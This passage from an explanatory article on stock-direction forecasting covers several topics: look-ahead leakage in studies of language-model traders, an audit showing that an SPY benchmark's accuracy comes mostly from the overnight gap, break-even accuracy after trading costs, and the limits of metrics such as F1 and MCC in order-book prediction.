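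Using real names instead of aliases changed the model's reasoning much more than its returns. With research tools, its median return was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% with aliases. With a fixed table of data, it was −3.61% with real names and −3.76% with aliases. The study shows that a model can trade on what it learned in training, but not that doing so raised its returns. It measures returns, not directional accuracy. The other nine models ran only with masking, so their results with and without it can't be compared.

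Masking doesn't remove the effect of a rising market either. From January 2024 to April 2026, the ten masked models returned between −24% and +85%, and five beat the index's 37%. Zhu and colleagues then separated out the returns that came from the market and from general styles such as buying recent winners. Only Claude Opus 4.7's choice of shares added to its return, by 0.2%.

Wang's two studies, from November 2026, contain stronger evidence that memory can raise accuracy. In the first, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common direction. But when Wang gave the model market data and asked for a forecast, adding the company names did not improve the result.

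The second study covers 598 earnings announcements by large US companies. GPT-5.6 Luna was given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, and predicted whether the share would beat the S&P 500 around the announcement. It was right for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The drop alone is weak evidence that the model had learned the outcomes in training, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The 59.2% is stronger evidence, because the model had nothing to base a forecast on.

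The contrast is clearer for a trading program based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. With company names included, its accuracy fell from 58% before the cutoff to 45% after it, and its average result fell from a gain of 0.33% per announcement to a loss of 0.26%. With the names masked, it gained only 0.01% per announcement before the cutoff.

Testing only on events after the cutoff would solve this, but there are seldom enough of them. Wang had 75 announcements from after every model's cutoff, so a model needed more than 62.7% accuracy for a significant result. The clean period also starts later with each new model.

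Another solution is to train language models only on text up to a given date, as in *DatedGPT* (2026). The paper compares such models with versions whose training text ran past the test period, using portfolios based on each model's sentiment scores for the news. With the later text, the average return rose from 0.283% to 0.330% for one model and from 0.059% to 0.097% for another. This look-ahead therefore produced about a seventh of the first model's apparent return and two-fifths of the second's.

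### Auditing the SPY benchmark

*A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, by Alex Chen, avoids most of these leaks. It uses daily SPY prices from February 1993 to March 2024 and tests on the last 800 trading days. Each day, Chen refits the models on all earlier days, using settings that don't depend on the test data. The label covers one day, so the test needs no gap between training and test days, and using a single fund avoids the problem of missing companies. But SPY is a favourable choice, because it ranked fourth in Chen's separate screen of 541 US securities for how well the method predicted the close.

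Logistic regression's accuracy of 71.09% needs explaining, since XGBoost reached 58.45% and the always-up rule 52.57%. XGBoost's F1 score was 52.3%, below the always-up rule's 69% (by our calculation), but F1 doesn't indicate skill here because it favours constant "up" forecasts.

XGBoost predicted a move of at least 2% on only 20 days and was correct on 18 of them (90%). It was correct on all five of those days when it predicted a move of at least 3%. The 95% interval for 18 correct forecasts out of 20 runs from 68% to 99%. Chen reports the number of days and warns against relying on these figures.

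The more serious problem is that part of the move being predicted has already happened when the model makes its forecast. The label compares today's close with yesterday's close, and the inputs are the opening and closing prices of the two previous days and today's opening price. The overnight gap from yesterday's close to today's open can therefore be calculated from the inputs. Chen discloses that the forecast comes after the open, but in places describes the task as predicting the move from open to close, which the label does not measure.

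Six days of SPY prices from Robot Wealth's *Revisiting overnight vs intraday equity returns* show the difference.

| Date in 2024 | Overnight gap | Open to close | Close to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | −0.13% | −0.15% | −0.29% |
| May 23 | +0.59% | −1.31% | −0.73% |
| May 24 | +0.36% | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| May 28 | +0.16% | −0.09% | +0.07% |
| May 29 | −0.78% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| May 30 | −0.30% | −0.36% | −0.66% |

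The direction of the gap matches the close-to-close label on five of the six days, but the open-to-close move on only three. On May 28, a forecast of "up" would have counted as correct even though anyone who bought at the open had lost money by the close.

To see how far this goes, let v be the share of the daily variance that comes from the overnight gap. Suppose the overnight and daytime moves are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The gap then has an R² of v, and by the earlier conversion from R², someone who simply repeats its direction has an expected accuracy of

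1/2 + arcsin(√v) / π

With v = 0.35, this is about 70%. Two studies report standard deviations from which v can be calculated for SPY. Leung and Kang's *Asynchronous ADRs* (2016) gives daily figures, and Lou and colleagues give quarterly ones.

| Study | Period | Overnight | Daytime | v | Accuracy from the gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and Kang | 2004–2014 | 0.70% | 1.02% | 0.32 | 69% |
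| Lou and colleagues | 1997–2023 | 5.55% | 6.33% | 0.43 | 73% |

The higher figure probably overstates v here, because Lou and colleagues define the opening price as an average over the first half hour of trading, which counts some of the morning's movement as overnight. Haghani, White and colleagues (2025), of the investment firm Elm Wealth, say daytime risk is 50% higher than overnight risk. If by risk they mean volatility, v is 0.31 and the accuracy is again 69%.

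The assumption of independence seems reasonable. Lou and colleagues find a correlation of only 0.01 between the two parts, and *The fine structure of volatility feedback II* (2013) finds that the overnight and daytime variances of individual shares add up to the daily variance to within 2%. But real returns are not normally distributed, so the percentages are approximate.

Logistic regression's accuracy of 71.09%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 74%, is about what the gap alone would give. We infer that the model relies mostly on the gap and adds little or no forecasting ability of its own. The benchmark doesn't report the gap rule's accuracy, and neither study's v is specific to the 2021 to 2024 test period, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

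Other results in the benchmark fit this explanation. If daytime moves have a standard deviation of 1.02%, a market that opens 0.5% above or below the previous close will end the day on the same side of that close about 69% of the time. For a 1% gap, the figure is about 84%. Accuracy should therefore rise with the size of the predicted move, as it did for XGBoost. Logistic regression was also right 81% of the time about whether the day's high would exceed the previous day's, which is already certain whenever the market opens above the previous day's high.

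The tree models may have scored lower because they forecast a price by combining prices from the training data, so they can hardly forecast one above the previous record. After a record close, they will tend to forecast "down" whatever the gap. The test period contained many record closes, which would help explain why XGBoost correctly forecast only 43% of the rises and LightGBM only 25%.

Whether anyone could profit also depends on the timing. In a trading simulation in an appendix to the benchmark, XGBoost's signals earned 239% before costs, compared with 35% for holding SPY. The simulation includes the whole move from the previous day's close in the trader's return, although the signal arrives only after the current day's open. Chen presents the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence.

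A real buyer would get only the open-to-close part of the return, which has had little upward drift. According to Elm Wealth's *Still Working the Night Shift* (2025), $1 held in SPY only during the day grew to $1.20 over 30 years, while $1 held only overnight grew to $17.27.

Labelling each day by whether its close is above its open, while keeping the same inputs, models and days, would show whether the gap explains logistic regression's 71%. The always-up rule's score would then be the share of days that closed above their open. If logistic regression dropped to about that level, its 71% came from the gap. If it stayed several points above, its forecasts would contain information that a trader could still act on.

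### When the market changes

Even a test without leaks describes the past. Chen also tested XGBoost separately on three periods.

| Period | Test days | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 452 | 60.98% |
| 2013–2019 | 528 | 55.60% |
| 2020–2023 | 269 | 65.30% |

The gap of almost 10 points between the last two is larger than chance would normally produce. But Chen's period labels, "crisis", "bull" and "COVID", may be misleading, because the model trained on about 70% of the days in each period. If the test days came last, as they should, the "crisis" result covers 2011 and 2012, after the worst of the financial crisis, and the "COVID" result covers roughly mid-2022 to mid-2023.

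Chen gives no always-up score for each period, so the table doesn't show whether the model's skill changed. The S&P 500 rose on 59.7% of days in 2019, so a model with 55.6% accuracy could well have done worse than the always-up rule in a test that included that year.

A shift in the base rate can make an unchanged model look much better or worse. The invented Model A correctly forecasts 56% of rises and 54% of falls. Its accuracy would be 55.1% at the 2021 base rate (56.7%) and 54.9% at the 2022 base rate (43.0%), but its excess accuracy would go from −1.6 points to +11.9. Someone monitoring a live model should therefore track its success on rises and falls separately.

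The shift also spoils calibration. If only the base rate changed between those two years, a probability of 0.55 from a model calibrated on 2021 should have been about 0.41 in 2022. Nobody could have made this correction in January 2022, because a forecaster needs about 100 trading days of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large. The forecaster would typically have noticed around the end of May.

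The smaller a model's edge was, the longer it takes to detect that the edge has gone, because accuracy falls by less. Suppose a model's accuracy drops to 50% and the forecaster runs a one-sided test at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the forecaster needs about 150 trading days of live forecasts if the model's accuracy used to be 60%, 610 days (2.4 years) if it was 55%, and 3,900 days (15 years) if it was 52%. A fund that ranks hundreds of shares against each other every day can detect a drop sooner, because it collects more independent evidence per day.

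If a forecaster checks the record every day, even a good model will eventually show a bad run. A cumulative-sum chart allows for this. To watch for a drop in accuracy from 55% to 50%, the forecaster starts at zero, adds 0.105 for every wrong forecast and subtracts 0.095 for every correct one, never letting the total fall below zero. If the total reaches 3, the forecaster investigates. With independent daily forecasts, a model that stays at 55% will cause a false alarm about once in 14 years on average, while one that has dropped to 50% will cause an alarm after about 20 months on average.

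SPY's tendency to gain overnight shows how hard it is to interpret a short record. In June 2022, a fund company launched products to exploit this tendency, but it closed them little more than a year later. Elm Wealth suspects trading costs were a large part of the reason. Klement, in *Explaining overnight returns in the US*, considers the S&P 500's overnight effect a likely statistical fluke. Robot Wealth found in 2024 that most of SPY's gains since 2000 had still come overnight, but a 24-year total is weak evidence about the most recent two years.

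Large leaks show up much sooner. If a flawed test gave a model 65% accuracy and its true accuracy is 50%, about 65 days of live forecasts will usually reveal the leak. However, a live record of directional accuracy would not expose the timing problem in the SPY benchmark, because today's opening price is available when the model makes its forecast. The model could still be right about 70% of the time, and only the trader's actual returns would reveal the problem.

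## Working out whether the forecast is worth acting on

A forecast that is right more often than chance, in a test without data leakage, can still lose money for anyone who trades on it. Profit depends on how much the correct trades gain, how much the wrong ones lose and what each trade costs.

### The break-even share of correct trades

Suppose correct trades gain W on average, wrong trades lose L, and every trade costs c, whether it wins or loses. The cost covers both buying and selling. If a share p of the trades are correct,

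average profit per trade = pW − (1 − p)L − c

The trader breaks even when this is zero, which happens at

p = (L + c) / (W + L)

p is the precision of the "up" forecasts if the trader only buys, and directional accuracy over all trades if the trader also bets on falls.

An index with a daily standard deviation of 1% moves by about 0.8% on an average day. If gains and losses are both 0.8% and trading costs 0.1%, then 0.9/1.6, or 56.25%, of forecasts must be correct to break even. At a cost of 0.02%, the break-even share is 51.25%. A model with a modest edge can exceed 51.25% but seldom 56.25%.

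A trader who is right most of the time can still lose money if the losses are larger than the gains. If gains average 0.5% and losses 0.9%, a trader who is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.06% per trade before costs (0.6 × 0.5% − 0.4 × 0.9% = −0.06%). To break even, the trader would have to be right 64% of the time with no trading costs, or 71% with a cost of 0.1% per trade. In the 20-day example from the first section, the nine gains averaged 0.48% and the four losses 1.2%, so the model needed a precision of 71.5% to break even and had 69%. W and L should come from the model's own trades, because the market's average moves wouldn't show a tendency to catch small rises and miss large falls.

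The holding period matters because typical price moves grow with the square root of time, while the cost of a trade stays the same. The next table scales the 0.8% daily move to other periods, assuming gains and losses are the same size.

| Holding period | Average move | Break-even at a cost of 0.1% | Break-even at a cost of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0.04% | Impossible | 75% |
| One hour | 0.31% | 66% | 53% |
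| One day | 0.80% | 56% | 51% |
| One week | 1.8% | 52.8% | 50.6% |
| One month | 3.7% | 51.4% | 50.3% |

A trader can also save money by keeping a position while the forecast stays the same. If "up" forecasts come in runs of five days, a cost of 0.1% for a purchase and sale together comes to 0.02% per daily forecast.

Model A illustrates the difference. Over 1,000 days, it made 297 correct and 216 wrong "up" forecasts. The figures below are total returns without compounding. They assume that every move is 0.8%, that cash earns nothing, and that "up" and "down" forecasts come in random order, which gives about 250 separate runs of "up" forecasts.

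| Way of trading | Cost of 0.1% | Cost of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell again on every "up" day | 13.5% | 54.5% |
| Stay invested through each run of "up" days | 40% | 60% |
| Buy once and hold | 48% | 48% |

Both ways of using Model A make money at either cost, but at 0.1% an investor would have earned more by buying and holding. With the cheaper way of trading, Model A earns more than holding only if buying and selling costs less than about 0.07%. Chu (2023) similarly found, in a study of a share index, that trading on machine-learning forecasts one period ahead could earn more than buying and holding when transaction costs were low.

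### From break-even to a decision threshold

The same formula gives a threshold for a single forecast. Let p now be the model's probability of a rise, W the average size of a rise and L the average size of a fall. An investor in cash should buy for one period only if

p > (L + c) / (W + L)

An investor who already owns the share avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)L − pW by selling for one period, and pays c to get out and back in. Selling is worthwhile only if

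p < (L − c) / (W + L)

Between the two thresholds, the best decision is not to trade. With moves of 0.8% and a cost of 0.1%, this band runs from 43.75% to 56.25%. With a cost of 0.02%, it runs from 48.75% to 51.25%.

Many direction models rarely produce a probability outside the wider band. The calibrated model in the earlier reliability table gave a probability of 0.56 or above on 140 of its 1,000 days, so at the higher cost an investor in cash would have bought on roughly one day in seven. None of its groups averaged less than 0.49, so an investor who already held the index would hardly ever have sold.

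The buying threshold should fall as volatility rises. At a cost of 0.1%, it is 62.5% in a calm market with average moves of 0.4%, and 52.5% in a turbulent one with average moves of 2%. A volatility forecast can therefore improve trading decisions without changing the forecast of direction. But the rule treats each period separately. If a high probability tends to last for several days, the expected gains add up and the investor can act on a weaker forecast.

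These calculations require calibrated probabilities. They also conflict with thresholds tuned to F1. Those thresholds never exceed 0.5, so an investor who follows them will buy at some probabilities where the expected profit is negative, unless rises are larger than falls by more than twice the trading cost.

*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for tying the evaluation of forecasts to decisions in this way, using an example with two actions and two possible outcomes. It also discusses the Kuipers score, a measure from weather forecasting. For stocks, the score is recall minus the share of falls wrongly forecast as "up", which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Model A's score is 0.560 − 0.460 = 0.10. If buying every period and never buying would earn the same, the profit from following a model is proportional to its Kuipers score. If one of them would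 clearly earn more than the other, a model with a positive score can still be worth nothing to the trader.

### Forecast errors and profits

Economists have long known that a forecast with small errors may not be profitable. If a share rises by 0.3%, a trader who bets on a forecast of −0.1% loses money and one who bets on a forecast of +1.5% makes money, even though the second forecast's error is three times as large (1.2 percentage points versus 0.4).

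In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why firms pay for professional forecasts when measures such as root mean squared error often show that a naive model does about as well. They measured the profits from using the forecasts and found that these were only very weakly related to the usual error statistics.

A follow-up, *Professional economic forecasts*, instead uses directional accuracy, which earlier work on interest rates had found to be highly correlated with profits. By that measure, professional forecasts of US national output beat the cheaper alternatives. The correlation supports scoring forecasts on direction, but it may not hold for shares, where a few large moves can determine the overall profit or loss.

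The Economics Network, which produces teaching material for economists, gives an extreme example of two forecasts. One has a mean squared error of 11 and the other 44,558, but only the second passes a significance test for predicting the sign.

Reliability may be another reason to use a forecast. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats the reduction in error relative to a benchmark as if it were an investment return, and divides its average by its volatility. For the shortest-horizon forecasts of US economic growth, several machine-learning models reduced the average error by more than a survey of professional forecasters did, but the survey failed badly far less often. Someone judging a direction model could apply the same calculation to its monthly profit relative to buying and holding.

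Jean Dessain tested the link between models' scores and their profits on shares, in work summarised in Macrosynergy's *Measuring the value-added of algorithmic trading strategies*. Dessain first reviewed 190 articles on predicting returns with machine learning, in which error measures were among the most popular metrics, with 187 uses. Dessain then applied five kinds of algorithm, with various settings, to 28 shares in the Dow Jones index, producing 980 series of daily returns. The models trained on 15 years of prices and traded for the next five. Whenever the predicted return was positive, they bought the share and held it for one day, at a cost of 0.10% per transaction.

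Lower errors did not go with higher profits. Most error measures were higher for the more profitable models, though these correlations were too small to be significant. The exception was mean absolute percentage error, which was lower for models with better risk-adjusted returns. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were all positively correlated with returns, and the correlations were strongest for accuracy and F1.

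Dessain nevertheless rejects both groups of measures, the second because it ignores the size of gains and losses. The results support accuracy more than that verdict suggests. F1's success may be partly an artefact, since it favours frequent "up" forecasts, which also earn more when shares are rising. The 980 series all come from the same 28 companies and five years, so they amount to far fewer than 980 independent tests.

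Dessain's alternative is the discriminant ratio, or D-ratio, which compares an algorithm with buying and holding the same asset:

D = 1 + (R of the algorithm − R of holding) / |R of holding|

R is the annual return divided by value-at-risk, a loss that the investment should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in 20. Dessain adjusts value-at-risk for skewness and for how common extreme returns are. Suppose holding returns 8% with a value-at-risk of 2%, and an algorithm returns 7% with a value-at-risk of 1.4%. R is 4 for holding and 5 for the algorithm, so D is 5/4, or 1.25. The algorithm's return is 12.5% lower than holding's, but its value-at-risk is 30% lower.

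A D above 1 means the algorithm beat holding after allowing for risk, so D is a better guide than accuracy to whether a forecast is useful. D is unreliable when the asset's price hardly moved over the test period. If holding returns 0.1% and an algorithm returns 2%, both with a value-at-risk of 2%, D is 20 even though the returns differ by less than two percentage points.

### Option prices as the cost of an error

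Past average gains and losses may be poor estimates for the next month. In *Bi-objective Cost-sensitive Machine Learning*, James, Leung and Prokhorov (2023) take the costs of errors from option prices instead. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, and a put option the right to sell. An investor who expects a rise can buy a call, but loses the price of the call if the index falls. They therefore use the price of a call as the cost of a false "up" and, by the same reasoning, the price of a put as the cost of a missed rise.

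They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees to minimise an equal mix of the usual loss and this expected cost. The models forecast the direction of the S&P 500, NASDAQ-100 and Dow Jones over 10 and 30 days. The table shows the 10-day results, averaged over the three indexes. In the long/short strategy, investors bet against an index after a "down" forecast, and in the long-only strategy they switch to bonds. Both include trading costs of 0.3% of the value traded and another 0.1% for getting a worse price than expected.

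| | Logistic, usual loss | Logistic, option costs added | Trees, usual loss | Trees, option costs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" forecasts | 57% | 68% | 56% | 78% |
| F1 for "up" | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.4% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| Average return after a "down" forecast | +0.42% | +0.28% | +0.63% | +0.58% |
| Annual return, long/short | 1.7% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 7.7% |
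| Annual return, long-only | 9.6% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 12.4% |

Adding the option costs raised F1 and returns but not balanced accuracy, probably because the new models forecast "up" more often in a rising market. The boosted trees earned 7.7% a year with a balanced accuracy of 50%, the level of a coin toss. The published scores imply that indexes rose in about 65% of the ten-day periods, so the always-up rule would have had an F1 of about 0.79, higher than any model's. For each of the four models, indexes also rose on average after "down" forecasts, so betting on those falls lost money.

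The cost function probably pushed the models towards "up" because it increases linearly with the probability given to the wrong outcome. If the true chance of a rise is 65% and the two errors cost the same, the expected cost is lowest when the model predicts a rise with 100% probability. The two errors usually cost about the same, because calls and puts with a strike price near the current index level have similar prices. Option prices then mainly give turbulent periods more weight, since both kinds of option cost more when traders expect large moves.

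One result does suggest a real benefit. With option costs added, the 10-day logistic regression caught 45% of falls larger than one standard deviation, up from 44%, but only 34% of small falls, down from 49%. Missing more small falls while still catching the large ones is a sensible trade for an investor. With the boosted trees, however, the share of large falls caught dropped from 38% to 21%. James and colleagues acknowledge that one could change the decision threshold instead, but they don't compare their method with that simpler one.

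### When a small edge pays

An edge too small to matter on one trade can be valuable over thousands. In 1989 Richard Grinold published what fund managers call the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio ≈ information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio is the annual return in excess of a benchmark, divided by the volatility of that excess. The information coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and breadth is the number of independent bets a year. The information ratio grows with the square root of breadth because expected profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation of the total profit grows only with the square root of that number.

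If rises and falls are equally common and every move is the same size, a forecaster who is right 52% of the time has an information coefficient of 2 × 0.52 − 1, or 0.04. Trading reduces this by the cost divided by the size of the move. With moves of 0.8%, a cost of 0.02% leaves 0.015 and a cost of 0.1% leaves −0.085.

| Independent bets a year | Ratio without costs | Cost of 0.02% | Cost of 0.1% |
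|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.29 |
| 252 | 0.63 | 0.24 | −1.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 0.47 | −2.69 |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 1.50 | −8.50 |

At a cost of 0.02%, a trader who makes one bet each trading day would lose money in about four years out of ten. With 10,000 bets a year, the trader would lose money in about one year in 15. At a cost of 0.1%, the forecaster is right too rarely to break even, so making more bets makes a loss more certain.

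Independent bets are harder to find than the formula suggests, because shares tend to rise and fall together. Funds make their bets more independent by ranking shares, buying the highest-ranked and betting against the lowest-ranked.

Some of the best evidence for classification comes from this kind of portfolio. In *Machine Learning Classification and Portfolio Construction*, Bai and Pukthuanthong (2026) found that classification produced better portfolios than regression, which predicts the return itself, even though direction labels discard the size of moves. They combined boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network, and weighted the shares by company size. The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 2.08 when the models predicted classes and 1.39 when the same kinds of model predicted returns. The advantage persisted after transaction costs.

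*Machine Learning Classification and Portfolio Allocation*, an earlier working paper (Bai and Pukthuanthong, 2021), explains the basic method. Each month the models estimate each share's probability of landing in the top tenth of returns, the bottom tenth or the middle. The portfolio buys the shares most likely to be in the top tenth and bets against those most likely to be in the bottom tenth. From 1983 to 2021 this version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.67 with shares weighted by company size and 3.35 with equal weights. The lower figure is more realistic for a large fund, because equal weights put more money into small companies, whose shares cost more to trade.

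These results don't show that plain up-or-down accuracy measures a forecast's value, because the labels pick out the most extreme returns and so keep much of the information about size that an up-or-down label loses. The 2026 study also found that classification's advantage over regression grew with the number of classes, which suggests that this information matters. Labels probably also help by limiting the influence of a few enormous returns on the fitted model.

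The working paper also supports trading only on confident forecasts. It measures a model's uncertainty about a share by entropy, which is zero bits when one class has a probability of 100% and 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.92 bits. One additional bit was associated with a 9% reduction in how often the most likely class was correct.

### Forecasting the order book

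A trader who forecasts share prices a few seconds ahead can make a huge number of bets, but each price move is tiny. These forecasts are usually based on a share's order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. The bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will take. The spread is the ask minus the bid, and the mid-price is halfway between them.

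Suppose the bid is $30.00 and the ask is $30.01. Someone who buys immediately pays $30.01. If both prices then rise by one cent, an "up" forecast for the mid-price was correct, but the buyer can sell only at the new bid, which is also $30.01, and makes nothing. In the break-even formula, W, L and c are all one cent, so the trader has to be right 100% of the time to break even. Traders can avoid paying the spread by posting their own offers and waiting, but then they may never trade.

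*Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting* (Briola, Bartolucci and Aste, 2024) tested a neural network called DeepLOB on 2017 to 2019 data from 15 large US companies. The network receives the last 100 states of the order book and forecasts whether the mid-price will rise by at least one cent, fall by at least one cent or stay "stable". The forecast horizon is 10, 50 or 100 changes to the book. For Bank of America, ten changes took less than a second 78% of the time.

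With the same one-cent cut-off for every share, the share of "stable" outcomes in the training data varied enormously.

| | 10 updates | 50 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 95% | 82% | 72% |
| Charter Communications | 31% | 7% | 4% |

Bank of America traded at $25 to $29 on average, with a spread of about one cent. Charter traded at more than $300, with an average spread of 29 cents in 2017. A one-cent rise is therefore unusual for Bank of America but almost meaningless for Charter, where it would cover about a thirtieth of the cost of buying and selling immediately.

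Briola and colleagues grouped the shares by spread and reported the MCC. They also proposed a measure based on completed transactions. It turns the forecasts into trades: a "down" forecast opens a bet on a fall, "stable" forecasts leave it open, and the next "up" forecast closes it and opens a bet on a rise. Applying the same procedure to the actual outcomes gives the trades that a perfect forecaster would have made. The measure, which they call p_T, is

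p_T = matching trades / (perfect trades + model's trades − matching trades)

A model's trade can match even if it starts slightly late, as long as it catches the move and does not close too early.

Two invented sequences of 13 forecasts show how far the measures can diverge. The first has an MCC of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.64, but it misses a change of direction and completes no correct trades. The second has an MCC of 0.11 and an F1 of 0.29 because many of its forecasts are "stable", but it catches every change of direction and has a p_T of 1.

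| Average spread | MCC at 10, 50 and 100 updates | p_T at 10, 50 and 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1.5 cents | 0.29, 0.36, 0.26 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 |
| About 1.5 to 3 cents | 0.13, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.09, 0.05 |
| Above about 3 cents | 0.11, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.04, 0.04 |

Shares with the tightest spreads were by far the easiest to predict. Their MCC of 0.29 is far above what daily direction models achieve, and with this much data it is very unlikely to be luck. But at ten updates, their p_T was lower than the middle group's, even though their MCC was more than twice as high.

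The error rates for the tight-spread group show why the network's skill there is hard to use. Combined with the class frequencies in the test data, they imply that at ten updates about 22% of "up" forecasts were followed by a rise, 71% by no change and 7% by a fall. Rises made up 7% of all outcomes, so a rise was about three times as likely after an "up" forecast as it was overall. Yet if the spread and every move were exactly one cent, someone who bought at the ask on each "up" forecast and sold at the bid would have lost about 0.85 cents per share. The network's accuracy was a little above 70%, while a constant forecast of "stable" would have been right between 79% and 94% of the time, depending on the stock.

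Keeping only the most confident forecasts improved the MCC but reduced p_T. For Bank of America at 50 updates, requiring a minimum probability of 0.9 raised the MCC from 0.43 to 0.69 but cut p_T from 0.11 to 0.02, because it removed many of the signals that open and close trades. Briola and colleagues treat this mismatch as a weakness of the MCC, but it is also a weakness of p_T, which counts every skipped trade as a failure even though a trader who pays the spread should skip most of them. Even a high p_T would not establish a profit, because it leaves out costs and the size of price moves.

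Briola and colleagues did not simulate profits because simulating trades on past data requires assuming that every order is filled, that the trader is fast enough and that the orders don't move the price. The journal version, *Deep limit order book forecasting* (2025), keeps their main conclusion that high forecasting power does not necessarily produce signals a trader can act on.

Another approach is to build the trading cost into the label. *TLOB* (Berti and Kasneci, 2025) tries this in one of its tests. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and order-book data for Tesla and Intel from January 2015, recorded after every 500 shares traded. The main tests use three classes, with the cut-off set at the average price change to keep the classes fairly even in size. The paper then repeats the Tesla test with the cut-off set at the average spread.

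| Snapshots ahead | F1, average-change cut-off | F1, spread cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| 100 | 39.8% | 36.5% |
| 200 | Not tested | 30.8% |

F1 fell by two to three points, which Berti and Kasneci attribute mainly to greater class imbalance. If these are macro F1 scores, forecasts without any information should score at most 33% on average, so the scores show a slight edge at 100 snapshots and none at 200.

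The change in the labels matters more than the drop in F1. At horizons shorter than 50 snapshots, about 99% of Tesla's moves were smaller than the spread. For Intel the figure was 99.99%, so Berti and Kasneci could not run the test. With the original cut-off, the same model had an F1 of 80% for Intel at ten snapshots, but almost none of the moves it predicted were large enough to cover the cost of buying and selling immediately.

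High scores on order-book data have also often failed to carry over to other data. For years most researchers used FI-2010, which covers five Finnish companies over ten days in June 2010. Briola and colleagues consider it too simple, and note that it comes already filtered and labelled, so nobody can reconstruct the original book. When Prata and colleagues benchmarked the field's deep-learning models in 2023, DeepLOB had an F1 of 62% to 78% on FI-2010, depending on the horizon, and the best model reached 92%. But according to Berti and Kasneci, Prata and colleagues also found that the models' scores often converged towards low values on more varied data. When Berti and Kasneci tested DeepLOB on Tesla themselves, it scored only 34% to 37%.

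Berti and Kasneci suspect that markets have also become harder to predict, because traders exploit patterns until they disappear. Their model's F1 for Intel was 66.9% on one day in June 2012 and 60.2% on one day in January 2015. They say the result is statistically significant because each day contains hundreds of thousands of orders. However, orders on the same day share the same market conditions, so this is closer to a comparison of two observations. The model's F1 at the shortest horizon was also higher for bitcoin in 2023 (75%) than for Tesla in 2015 (61%), which doesn't fit a simple decline. A proper test would need many days from each year, with the same shares and the same label.
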